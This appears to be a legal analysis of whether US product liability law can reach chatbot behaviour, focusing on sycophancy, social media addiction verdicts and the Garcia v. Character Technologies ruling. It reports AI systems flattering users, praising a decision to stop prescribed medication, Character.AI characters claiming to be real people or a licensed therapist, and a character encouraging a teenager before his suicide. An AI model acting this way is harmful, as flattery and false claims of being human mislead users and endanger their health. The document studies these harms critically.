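# Product liability for trained model behavior: design defects, foreseeable misuse and sycophantic chatbots

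## Product liability and trained dispositions: the basic concepts

Product liability is the law that makes manufacturers and sellers pay when a defective product injures someone. In the United States it is mainly state law. Judges developed most of it case by case, and legislatures have since rewritten parts of it. Its textbook examples are physical objects such as trucks and power tools, but injured people and their families now bring the same claims against the makers of chatbots, programs that use a large language model to reply to users. *Testing The Boundaries Of Product Liability For AI Products* (O'Neill and Damsky, 2025) describes three early suits in which parents allege that a chatbot's design contributed to their child's death.

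Such plaintiffs are partly challenging a disposition the model acquired in training, meaning a stable tendency to respond in a certain way across many conversations. Sycophancy is the disposition to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The law is unsettled on whether such a disposition can be a defect.

In a hypothetical example, the medication case, a user tells a chatbot that they are going to stop taking a prescribed medicine because they feel well. The chatbot praises the decision. The user stops the medicine and ends up in the hospital.

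Users have reported similar cases. In April 2025 OpenAI released an unusually flattering version of GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* reports that one Reddit user described telling the chatbot about stopping their medication and getting the answer "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes another user, whom ChatGPT also praised after they claimed to have stopped medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. These are users' own accounts, and OpenAI declined to comment on the Reddit one.

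### Three kinds of defect

American courts generally sort product defects into three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, such as a truck that leaves the factory with a badly fitted bolt. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so every unit built to that design has it. Failure to warn means selling a product without adequate instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks.

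The type of defect alleged determines what the injured person has to prove. One example is *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma*, a 2007 Supreme Court of Texas decision included in CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*. Tiburicio Ledesma lost control of a Ford pickup with about 4,100 miles on it. Both sides agreed that the rear axle assembly had come apart, but they disagreed about whether that had caused the crash or resulted from it. The jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded $215,380. However, the trial judge had asked the jury whether some "condition" of the truck made it unreasonably dangerous, which could describe a design defect as well as a manufacturing defect. A manufacturing claim requires proof that the truck deviated from Ford's specifications, while a design claim in Texas requires proof of a safer alternative design. The jury had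 decided neither question, so the court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial.

In the medication case, a manufacturing claim would need some departure from what the developer planned. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1202. Strict Liability* (2025), one of the standard instructions that California judges read to juries, compares the product with the manufacturer's design or specifications, or with other typical units of the same product line. Comparing units would help a plaintiff only if something had gone wrong locally, such as a corrupted file on one server. If everyone who types that message is talking to the same model, no unit differs from the rest. The complaint is then about the design or the lack of a warning, unless the plaintiff can show that the model departed from the developer's own specifications.

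### Strict liability and negligence

A plaintiff can usually bring a product claim under strict liability or negligence. Under strict liability, a seller is liable for injury from a defective product without proof that the seller was careless. Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) explains that reasonable care is judged by what a reasonable person would have done in similar circumstances. The reasonable person is not the average person, who may occasionally text while driving.

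A strict liability claim requires a product, a defect, causation and injury. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), causation means that the product's failure to perform safely was a "substantial factor" in the harm, though it need not be the only cause. Injury normally means bodily harm or property damage. O'Neill and Damsky note that most states leave purely financial losses between contracting parties to contract law, so a user who lost money on a business plan that a chatbot had praised would find it much harder to win a product liability claim than one who was hospitalized. An injury does not prove a defect, because products that work as they should can still hurt people. Open Casebook gives the example of a driver who crashes a sound car into a shop.

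In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must prove both that a defect caused injury and that the defect resulted from the defendant's negligence, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2025). Strict liability therefore leaves the plaintiff with less to prove, at least in theory, if the thing sold counts as a product. The difference shrinks in design cases, because judging a design often means asking whether a better one was available, which is close to asking whether a careful company would have chosen it. A California appeals court even held in 1998 that the two claims "merge" in such cases.

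Plaintiffs still tend to plead both strict liability and negligence, and California allows this. Negligence has a large advantage for anyone suing over software because it does not require that the software be a product. In a Georgia case over a Snapchat feature, the plaintiffs sued only in negligence. O'Neill and Damsky think this was probably because Georgia's strict liability statute covers only "personal property sold as new."

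### The Restatements, and why the state matters

Lawyers arguing about product liability will cite a Restatement, a summary of judge-made law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of scholars, lawyers and judges. The Institute writes Restatements primarily for courts and intends them to reflect the law as it stands or as a court might appropriately state it (American Law Institute, 2025). The second option gives the Institute some room to steer the law. A Restatement is not itself law, but judges treat it as persuasive and sometimes adopt one of its rules as the rule of their state.

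Section 402A of the Second Restatement, from 1965, makes a commercial seller liable for "any product in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer." It applies even if the seller took all possible care, and even if the injured person never bought anything from the seller. Section 2 of the Third Restatement, from 1998, separates manufacturing, design and warning defects, which Section 402A does not. Sellers are still liable for manufacturing defects regardless of care, but design and warning claims depend on foreseeable risks that the seller could have reduced. A plaintiff claiming a design defect must identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible safer version, whose omission left the product "not reasonably safe." CALI describes that requirement as a main source of controversy over the new text. In the medication case, the plaintiff could argue under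 Section 402A that the chatbot was more dangerous than people expect, but under Section 2 would have to show what a better chatbot would have looked like.

The American Law Institute describes its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* as superseding section 402A, but the new Restatement does not bind states whose courts adopted 402A decades ago. O'Neill and Damsky, writing in December 2025, say that most jurisdictions still follow 402A. According to NYU Law's *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*, however, most courts have incorporated a weighing of risks and benefits into the older consumer expectations framework.

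So the same facts can fall under different rules in different states. Texas requires a safer alternative design. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (Steenson, 1998), Minnesota does not make a feasible alternative part of the plaintiff's initial case. California lets a plaintiff show either that a design is less safe than ordinary consumers expect or that its risks outweigh its benefits. If the plaintiff takes the risk-benefit route and makes an initial showing that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the product is not defective, which is a considerable help to a plaintiff who cannot examine how the product works internally.

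When the American Law Institute announced a project on AI liability in 2024, it chose to write Principles rather than a Restatement. It uses Principles mainly to advise legislatures, agencies and private actors. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor who leads the project, explained in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that there was not yet enough case law to restate.

The project's two leaders also favor different foundations in their own writing. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a qualified defense of negligence as the main basis for liability because it is more flexible and more sensitive to the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders. Borrowing from product liability, he would let a plaintiff reach a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance.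 Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, wants to revive section 402A, so that the test for a safety guardrail would be whether it performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Both views rely partly on a well-informed consumer's expectations, so they disagree less than their labels suggest.

### How a case moves through court

How much a court ruling settles depends heavily on the stage of the lawsuit. A lawsuit opens with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out factual allegations and legal theories. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, which California state courts call a demurrer. In a pleading-stage ruling on that motion, the court assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would add up to a valid legal claim.

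In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, caused her 14-year-old son to form an emotional attachment that ended in his suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims and treated the app as a product for some of them. The judge did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the death, and no jury weighed the evidence. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that the judge declined to certify an early appeal in July 2025 and that the parties announced a settlement on January 7, 2026.

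A case that survives this stage goes to discovery, where each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. For a chatbot, those documents could include training records and internal test results. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, which ends a claim without trial if the evidence could not support a verdict for the other side. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a fatal crash in a car running Tesla's Autopilot software, and a federal judge refused Tesla's request for summary judgment in June 2025. The plaintiffs had expert testimony and other evidence from which a jury could conclude that a defect in the software was a substantial factor in the harm. The judge had more to consider than the judge in Garcia did, but did not find that Autopilot was defective.

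Trial comes next. A court with hundreds of similar suits may pick a few to try individually as test cases, called bellwether trials. The results help the parties value and settle the remaining suits but do not decide them. The losing side can appeal, and appeals courts mostly review legal rulings, such as the faulty jury instruction in Ledesma's case. The largest group of chatbot cases, against OpenAI in San Francisco, was still pending in early December 2026.

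### How training produces a disposition

A language model is a very large mathematical function that turns input text into output text. Developers set its behavior in stages rather than writing its replies in advance.

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer gives the model an enormous body of text, including much of the internet, and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The pretrained model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, such as a cautious pharmacist's or a flattering friend's, but has no settled manner of its own.

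OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company carries out the next stages of training. Developers first train the model on examples of ideal responses. Then they give it a prompt, let it write replies, score the replies, and adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores come from several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the relative weight of these signals shapes the model's final behavior. Preference training is the part of this process that moves a model toward replies that people, or a model of their judgments, rate higher. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

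In the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, so how much each change contributed is uncertain. A change in what the training rewarded was apparently enough to make the model flatter people, so nobody at OpenAI needed to write an instruction to do so.

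The last layer is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. It changes the model's behavior without retraining. OpenAI edited it on a Sunday night to reduce the flattery quickly, then began restoring the older model on Monday. OpenAI says that memory, which carries over details from earlier chats, can also make sycophancy worse in some cases. The behavior a user sees therefore depends on both the trained model and the text around it.

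The model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same message can draw praise one time and caution the next. Each reply is an output. The disposition is the rate at which outputs of a certain kind occur, and only a count over many conversations can measure it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one such count in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). It sampled a million conversations, picked out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives, and used an automatic classifier to detect sycophancy. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, in 25% of those about relationships and in 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they did not. The classifier was itself a Claude model and may have mislabeled some conversations, so the differences between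 topics are probably more informative than any single figure.

A low rate of sycophancy can still affect many people. If 9% of guidance conversations were sycophantic and each were independent of the others, someone who asked for guidance ten times would have a 61% chance of at least one sycophantic conversation (1 − 0.91¹⁰). This is only a rough illustration, because real conversations with the same person are not independent.

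A lawsuit over a disposition is awkward because one output hurts the user, but the claim is about how often the model produces outputs like it. The transcript in the medication case cannot establish a disposition, because it could have come from a model that praises such decisions in one conversation in a thousand or from one that praises them in half. The plaintiff would want someone to send that message, and many variations of it, to the same version of the model and count how often it praises the decision. Finding the right version may take work, because Section 2 of the Third Restatement applies to the product as it was at the time of sale or distribution, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year.

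### The questions a court would face

If the user in the medication case sued for design defect and failure to warn, the court would have to work through roughly these questions. A negligence claim could go ahead even if the answer to the first part of question 1 were no, but the user would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

1. Is the chatbot a product, or is it a service or a form of speech? Does any immunity block the suit?
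2. Is the model's tendency to praise decisions like this one part of its design?
3. Is that design defective, either because it is less safe than ordinary consumers expect or because its risks outweigh the benefits of an agreeable model?
4. Could the developer have built a safer model at an acceptable cost?
5. Should the developer have expected people to rely on the chatbot this way? Did the praise help cause the hospital stay, or would the user have stopped the medicine anyway?
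6. Did the chatbot come with an adequate warning, and would a better one have changed what the user did?

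## How courts have treated software and social media designs

Plaintiffs who call a chatbot a product rely on an argument that earlier plaintiffs developed against publishers, app makers and social media companies. The argument separates the design of a thing from the ideas it conveys. Courts mostly accept that distinction but disagree about whether to treat software as design or as ideas.

### Books, charts and section 19

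The leading case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, decided in 1991 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Mushroom enthusiasts became severely ill after eating wild mushrooms that a reference book had led them to think were safe. They sued the publisher in strict liability, arguing that misleading information made the book defective. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, explains that the appeals court distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas and expression, which are not. Readers poisoned by toxic ink could presumably have brought a product claim, but these readers could not, because the alleged defect was in the book's information about mushrooms.

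Some information does fall under product liability, though. In *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1985), an aircraft crashed and its owner sued the publisher of a navigation chart that left out the highest land near the airport. A California appeals court held that strict liability could apply to the chart, according to the Los Angeles Superior Court's decision in *Social Media Cases* (2023). In *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit accepted rulings like this one, comparing a chart to a compass and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. That distinction is rather thin, since someone who checks mushrooms against a guide is also using it as a tool. The Ninth Circuit added that product liability might also apply to software that fails to produce the result it was designed for, but this remark is not binding because the case did not involve software.

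Section 19 of the Third Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption." Other things count if people distribute and use them in much the same way as tangible goods, but services do not. Electricity is the standard example of an intangible product. In *Pierce v. Pacific Gas & Electric Co.* (1985), a California appeals court allowed a strict liability claim over the electricity itself after a 7,000-volt surge entered a woman's home and gave her a severe shock. Most courts treat electricity as a product once it has passed the customer's meter.

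Section 19 takes no position on whether software is a product. Its commentary notes that commercial law treats mass-marketed software as goods and software written for one customer as a service, so lawyers have to argue by analogy. In California, the judge decides as a question of law whether something is a product, so a strict liability claim can fail on this point before it reaches a jury.

### Software cases on both sides

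*Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) is probably the closest of the older cases to a suit over an AI model. New Jersey's courts used a statistical model to estimate the risk of releasing defendants before trial. A released defendant killed the plaintiff's son, and the plaintiff sued the organization that had designed the model. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, held that the model was not a product, because nobody distributed it commercially and because "information, guidance, ideas, and recommendations" fall outside the Third Restatement's definition. The first reason would not help a company that sells chatbot subscriptions, but the second might, because chatbots often give recommendations. The opinion is not binding precedent, even within the Third Circuit.

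Judges have disagreed about whether ride-hailing apps are products. In *Doe v. Uber* (2020), a California trial judge held that Uber's app was not a product, partly because the plaintiffs had used it to get a ride, which is a service. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), the plaintiff blamed a crash on Lyft's app, which allegedly trained drivers to keep checking it while driving. A Florida judge held that the app was a product because Lyft had designed and distributed it and the claim concerned its design. The rulings are easier to reconcile than they look, because a ride is a service even if an app arranges it, while an app that distracts a driver causes harm in roughly the way a badly placed dashboard screen does.

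*Brookes* has been useful to later plaintiffs because the judge ruled at summary judgment, with a full factual record, but it may carry less authority than they would like. The US District Court for the Northern District of California describes the Florida court as an intermediate appellate court, but the citation is to a circuit court, Florida's main trial court.

*Hardin v. PDX* (2014) has facts close to the medication case. A woman went blind after taking a drug. Her pharmacy's software had shortened the patient leaflet, leaving out the manufacturer's most serious warning. The software company argued that information is not a product. The plaintiffs replied that the defective product was the program, not the information it produced. The company argued that this theory must fail. A California appeals court answered, "Maybe so, but at this early juncture we cannot so conclude," and let the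 claim continue.

In two other cases, the outcome depended on what the plaintiff blamed. In *Estate of B.H. v. Netflix* (2022), a family alleged that Netflix had recommended a show about suicide to a girl who later killed herself. The judge dismissed the product claim because there would have been no claim without the show. In a case against Omegle, a site that paired strangers for video calls, the plaintiff said the site should never have paired children with adults. The judge let that claim proceed because Omegle could have changed how it matched people without reviewing anything they said.

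These rulings are not strong authority for either side. Many of the judges who called software a service gave hardly any reasons, as Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers pointed out in the 2023 federal order, perhaps because nobody had contested the point. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a California judge found Facebook more like a service than a product, but did not consider whether its recommendation algorithms might be products, according to *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). Most of the rulings in favor of plaintiffs came at the pleading stage.

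### *Lemmon v. Snap* and Section 230

Companies that host other people's posts have a separate defense under Section 230, a 1996 federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In the Ninth Circuit, the defense applies if the defendant provides an interactive computer service, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information comes from another party. Social media plaintiffs mostly dispute the second condition.

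*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) gave plaintiffs a precedent for suing an app company over its product's design. Snap's app, Snapchat, is used to send photos and short videos, and it had a "speed filter" that displayed how fast the user was moving. Two boys died when their car left the road at over 100 miles per hour. One of them had the filter open. Their parents sued Snap for negligent design, arguing that the filter and the app's reward system together encouraged dangerous driving. The parents alleged that many users believed Snap would reward a post showing more than 100 miles per hour, and that Snap knew this.

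A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, and the Ninth Circuit reversed. The parents relied on a manufacturer's duty to take reasonable care in designing a product. Snap could have met that duty by removing or changing the filter, without altering or monitoring anything users posted. The Ninth Circuit therefore concluded that the claim did not treat Snap as a publisher. It did not decide whether the filter was dangerous or had caused the crash.

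The same reasoning can cover a failure to warn. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), attackers assaulted an aspiring model at a fake audition arranged through a website. The company allegedly knew about the scheme from an outside source. It could have warned her without removing or editing any posts, so Section 230 did not block her claim. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a man died after buying heroin from another user of a website that had recommended a discussion group to him and notified him of new messages. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claim because the site was merely publishing what its users wrote.

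It is less clear whether *Lemmon* also helps to show that an app is a product. Gonzalez Rogers read the Ninth Circuit as having assumed that the parents had a valid product-based negligence claim, perhaps because it seemed obvious. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court noted that nobody had raised the question on appeal. Kuhl's point is stronger as a matter of precedent, because a court does not settle an issue by assuming the answer.

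### Two rulings on the same allegations

Judges Kuhl and Gonzalez Rogers each had to decide whether social media platforms are products, and they issued their pleading-stage rulings about a month apart. Kuhl was handling the California state cases, and Gonzalez Rogers was handling the federal cases, which had been brought together in one court as multidistrict litigation (MDL 3047). Children and their families had sued the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. They alleged that the companies had designed the platforms to be addictive, and that compulsive use had led to depression, eating disorders and self-harm. They blamed features such as endless feeds, late-night notifications, and rewards such as "likes" that arrived at unpredictable intervals.

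On October 13, 2023, Kuhl ruled that the platforms were not products. She dismissed all four product liability claims, including two that alleged negligence but relied on product liability doctrine. She let a general negligence claim proceed against every company, along with a claim that Meta had fraudulently concealed risks.

Kuhl reasoned in part that courts had developed strict liability for a mass-production economy, in which consumers often had no contract with the manufacturer and struggled to prove what had gone wrong in a distant factory. Social media companies, by contrast, deal with their users directly. The plaintiffs also alleged that the companies knew about the harm and deliberately designed their products for compulsive use, so she saw no need for a doctrine that imposes liability without fault.

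She also thought that California's two tests for a design defect would not work for social media. Both the consumer expectations test and the risk-utility test assume a fairly static product with a known function, such as a lawn mower. But a grandmother may use social media only to see pictures of her grandchildren, a business to find customers, and a teenager to get comments on her photos, and the platforms adapt to each user over time. Kuhl compared applying product liability doctrine here to forcing "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole," and preferred to ask whether the companies had behaved carelessly.

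I find that the historical argument proves less than it seems to.

A carmaker that sells directly to drivers through its own website is still selling a product. Carelessness is also still hard to prove when the company holds most of the evidence. Kuhl anticipated this second objection and answered that if ease of proof and cost-shifting were enough, nearly every injury claim would become a product claim. That is a fair answer, but it leaves open which injury claims should count as product claims.

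Her point about varied uses is also weaker for the consumer expectations test, which is about safety, than for the risk-utility test. The grandmother and the teenager want different things from Instagram, but perhaps neither expects it to contribute to an eating disorder. Varied uses make the risk-utility test harder to apply, because a jury has to know which benefits to weigh against the risks. A platform that responds differently to each user can still have a single design. The plaintiffs alleged that every user of a platform got the same underlying software, and Kuhl accepted that allegation as true.

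Gonzalez Rogers's order of November 14, 2023, covered design and warning claims under New York and Georgia law, so some of her disagreement with Kuhl could reflect differences between states. But both judges worked mainly from section 19. Gonzalez Rogers rejected what she called the parties' "all or nothing" approach, in which the companies said their platforms were entirely services and the plaintiffs said the platforms were entirely products.

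The judge was skeptical of the plaintiffs' broad arguments. She reasoned that an app does not legally become a product because company documents call it one or because the company hires "product managers." The plaintiffs said that the apps were tangible because they made phones buzz, but she replied that the buzzing comes from the phone. They also compared downloading an app to buying a container from a shop, but she saw no resemblance. She declined to rely on commercial cases that treated software as goods, because they dated from the 1980s and mostly involved packages that included hardware. She dismissed the product claims under Ohio law because Ohio's statute covers only tangible products.

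For each alleged defect, she then asked whether the feature resembled something tangible and whether the complaint was about how the platform worked or about the ideas on it. Weak parental controls and age checks passed this test because medicine bottles have child-resistant caps and televisions have parental locks. The lack of limits on screen time passed because timers and alarms do a similar job. Obstacles to deleting an account also passed. Closing a bank account may involve a service, but users of these platforms had to delete their accounts themselves, and the process had nothing to do with anyone's ideas.

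Considering each feature separately matches the claim to the thing that allegedly caused the harm, and courts need not decide whether Facebook as a whole is a product or a service. But the results depend heavily on how a judge describes each feature. A cap on a medicine bottle shows that a lock can be part of a product, but not that an app is a product that can be defective for lacking one. Separating the features may also obscure how they work together. In *Lemmon*, the alleged danger came from the combination of a filter and a reward system.

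The method also left the hardest feature, the recommendation algorithm, untested. Gonzalez Rogers held that Section 230 barred the claims about these algorithms, which choose what each user sees next, so she did not have to decide whether they resemble tangible products. The features she found similar to tangible products mostly control access to the platform, such as who can sign up, how long they can use it and how they leave.

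Some commentators think Kuhl drew the line in the wrong place. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues for extending California's product liability law to social media. Kuhl's approach still left the plaintiffs with a substantial case. They could no longer win without proving negligence, but they could still obtain company documents and have a jury consider the design.

### From summary judgment to verdict

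On November 5, 2025, Kuhl refused to end the California cases at summary judgment. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that she again rejected the companies' Section 230 defense and sent three cases to bellwether trials. Bloomberg Law's *Social media giants must stand trial* (2025) describes these three as the first of thousands of cases on whether the companies designed their platforms to addict young people.

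The first plaintiff, known in court papers as K.G.M., was a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram at a young age. On March 25, 2026, after a five-week trial, the jury found against Meta and YouTube. It answered yes to all seven questions on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube. In two of those answers, the jury found that YouTube had been negligent in its design or operation and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The other five questions concerned failure to warn, including whether YouTube should have known of a danger to minors that users would not recognize. None required the jury to decide whether YouTube was a product or had a defect.

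Good Morning America reports that ten jurors sided with K.G.M. on every question and two sided with the companies. In a California civil case, nine of twelve jurors must agree. The verdict rested on negligence, including negligent failure to warn, and not on strict liability. In 2023, Kuhl had dismissed the failure-to-warn claims based on product liability but left open whether plaintiffs could bring such a claim on other grounds.

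The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. If the companies split the compensation in the same proportions, Meta would owe $4.2 million in total and YouTube $1.8 million. These sums are small for both companies, but thousands of similar claims were pending.

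On June 9, 2026, Kuhl denied Meta and YouTube's request to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to American Bazaar (2026), her reasons were that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices and that she had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content. Meta appealed in July, and Fortune (2026) reports that YouTube followed within about a week. Meta argues that the plaintiffs are trying to get around Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. No appellate court appears to have ruled yet.

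The second Los Angeles trial, in a case two plaintiffs brought against Meta and Snap, produced no verdict. Snap settled with both plaintiffs during jury selection, which began on October 28, 2026 (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). On October 30, Claims Journal reported that Meta had settled with a teenage plaintiff (*Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026).

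### The states' cases against Meta

State governments have won much larger sums, but on different legal grounds. On March 24, 2026, the day before the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta. The state had accused the company of breaking state consumer protection law, knowingly harming children's mental health and concealing what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly for youth treatment services, according to the Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). Neither amount rests on a finding of strict product liability.

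On August 26, 2026, Meta settled with a large group of states, ending a federal jury trial in Oakland early. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and change Facebook and Instagram. Reports differ on how many states took part. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) reports 47 states, the District of Columbia and a handful of territories, while Deese's *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (2026) reports 29 states. The lower figure may cover only the states in the federal trial. Meta (2026) refers to 52 attorneys general, which would fit 47 states, the District of Columbia and four territories.

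The settlement shows that design claims can be very expensive, but it does not establish that a platform is a product or that its design is defective. Meta may have been responding to the size of the possible penalties, the prospect of its chief executive testifying, or the risk of losing other cases. A chatbot plaintiff could point to the settlement in negotiations but not cite it as precedent.

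### What carries over to a system that writes its own content

Social media plaintiffs had reason to challenge design rather than content, because doing so avoided both Section 230 and *Winter*. Section 230 may be less of a concern for a chatbot plaintiff, because it protects companies from liability for information that someone else provided. Both 2023 rulings recognize that a company can be liable for its own content.

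That difference could make the navigation chart cases more useful. Kuhl thought those cases did not help the social media plaintiffs, who had carefully avoided claiming that anything on the platforms was inaccurate. Such a claim would have invited a Section 230 defense. The user in the medication case could openly claim that the chatbot's encouragement was bad advice and that they relied on it, as a pilot relies on a chart. The comparison is imperfect because praise for a decision may contain no false statement, unlike a chart that omits a mountain.

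*Winter* is a bigger obstacle for a chatbot plaintiff than it was for K.G.M. Her jury could consider endless feeds and notifications without judging any particular video, but a jury can detect sycophancy only by reading the chatbot's replies. The developer would argue that the user's complaint is about words and that, as in the Netflix case, there would be no claim without them. The user would answer, as the plaintiffs did in *Hardin*, that the defect is in the program. On that view, the replies are evidence of how the program behaves, as skid marks are evidence of how a car's brakes work.

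The judge in *Garcia* allowed product claims over defects in the Character.AI app but not over the ideas or expressions within it. McWaters and Stubblefield trace this distinction partly to *Brookes*. Sycophancy is hard to classify under it because it is a property of the software that users encounter only as expression.

Gonzalez Rogers's method would work well for some parts of a chatbot. A parent challenging missing age checks or time limits could use almost the same comparisons that she accepted. Those features would not help the user in the medication case, who could be an adult having one short conversation. That user has to challenge the chatbot's tendency to praise bad decisions, and the right physical comparison for that tendency is uncertain. A sycophantic chatbot is a little like a bathroom scale that shows whatever weight its owner hopes to see, which would be a product, but it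 is also like a flattering adviser, who provides a service.

Kuhl's objections to product liability apply at least as strongly to chatbots. People use the same chatbot to write code, plan meals and talk about grief, so their expectations may vary even more than those of social media users. But chatbot users could also turn to her alternative, a negligence claim, which K.G.M. won without showing that YouTube or Instagram was a product. They could try to show that a developer was careless in training or testing a model, or in failing to warn about it.

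The collective name of the California cases against OpenAI, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases," is not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product. The judge handling them does not have to follow Kuhl's ruling, because one trial court's ruling does not bind another. A published decision in the K.G.M. appeal would carry more weight, particularly on how far Section 230 and the First Amendment limit design claims. It is less likely to decide whether software is a product, because the jury never considered a strict liability claim.

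## Service, speech and immunity: the threshold defences in chatbot cases

A chatbot company facing an injury suit can try to end the case before anyone examines the chatbot's design. It can argue that the chatbot is a service, not a product, that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's replies as speech, or that Section 230 makes the company immune. The service defense is the narrowest because it removes strict liability but leaves ordinary negligence, while either of the other two could end the whole case.

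In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando addressed the service and speech defenses in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* but did not discuss Section 230. Her ruling was the first in the recent wave of chatbot suits, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025).

### What Megan Garcia alleged

Conway recounted Garcia's allegations in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). No jury ever tested them.

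Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on LaMDA, an early language model, as engineers at Google. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to such a model's text. The two engineers left, founded Character Technologies and launched the Character.AI app about a year later. In August 2024 the company announced a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Google, which rehired them.

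The app's "Characters" include celebrities and figures from fiction. They stutter, write "Uhm" and display the moving dots of someone typing. Many insist they are real people if a user asks. Until August 2024, the app was rated for ages 12 and over.

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly with Characters from *Game of Thrones*, sometimes sexually, and with one that claimed to be a licensed therapist. Within months he became withdrawn and quit his basketball team. A human therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found it and told his favorite Character that he could come home to her right away, and the Character encouraged him. He died by suicide moments afterward.

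Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct was not directed at Garcia herself. The founders could argue later that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them.

### The app and the ideas in it

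The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Garcia replied that it had some features of a service and many of a product. Florida follows section 402A of the Second Restatement, which gives examples of products, such as a car and a water heater, but does not define the term. Conway therefore looked at how other courts had treated software, including the Florida ruling that Lyft's app was a product.

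She then separated Garcia's complaints about content, such as the sexual conversations and what the Characters said about suicide, from those about design. The design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, offered no way to report problems, gave its Characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects." She held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app."

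The causal step in this reasoning is weak. Almost any harmful message reaches its reader through some feature of a product, and the family in the Netflix case could have said that the recommendation system made their daughter's exposure to the show possible. Conway also had little Florida authority. She relied on the Lyft ruling, which came from a trial court, and on a recommendation, never adopted by the district judge, in a case against the dating app Grindr.

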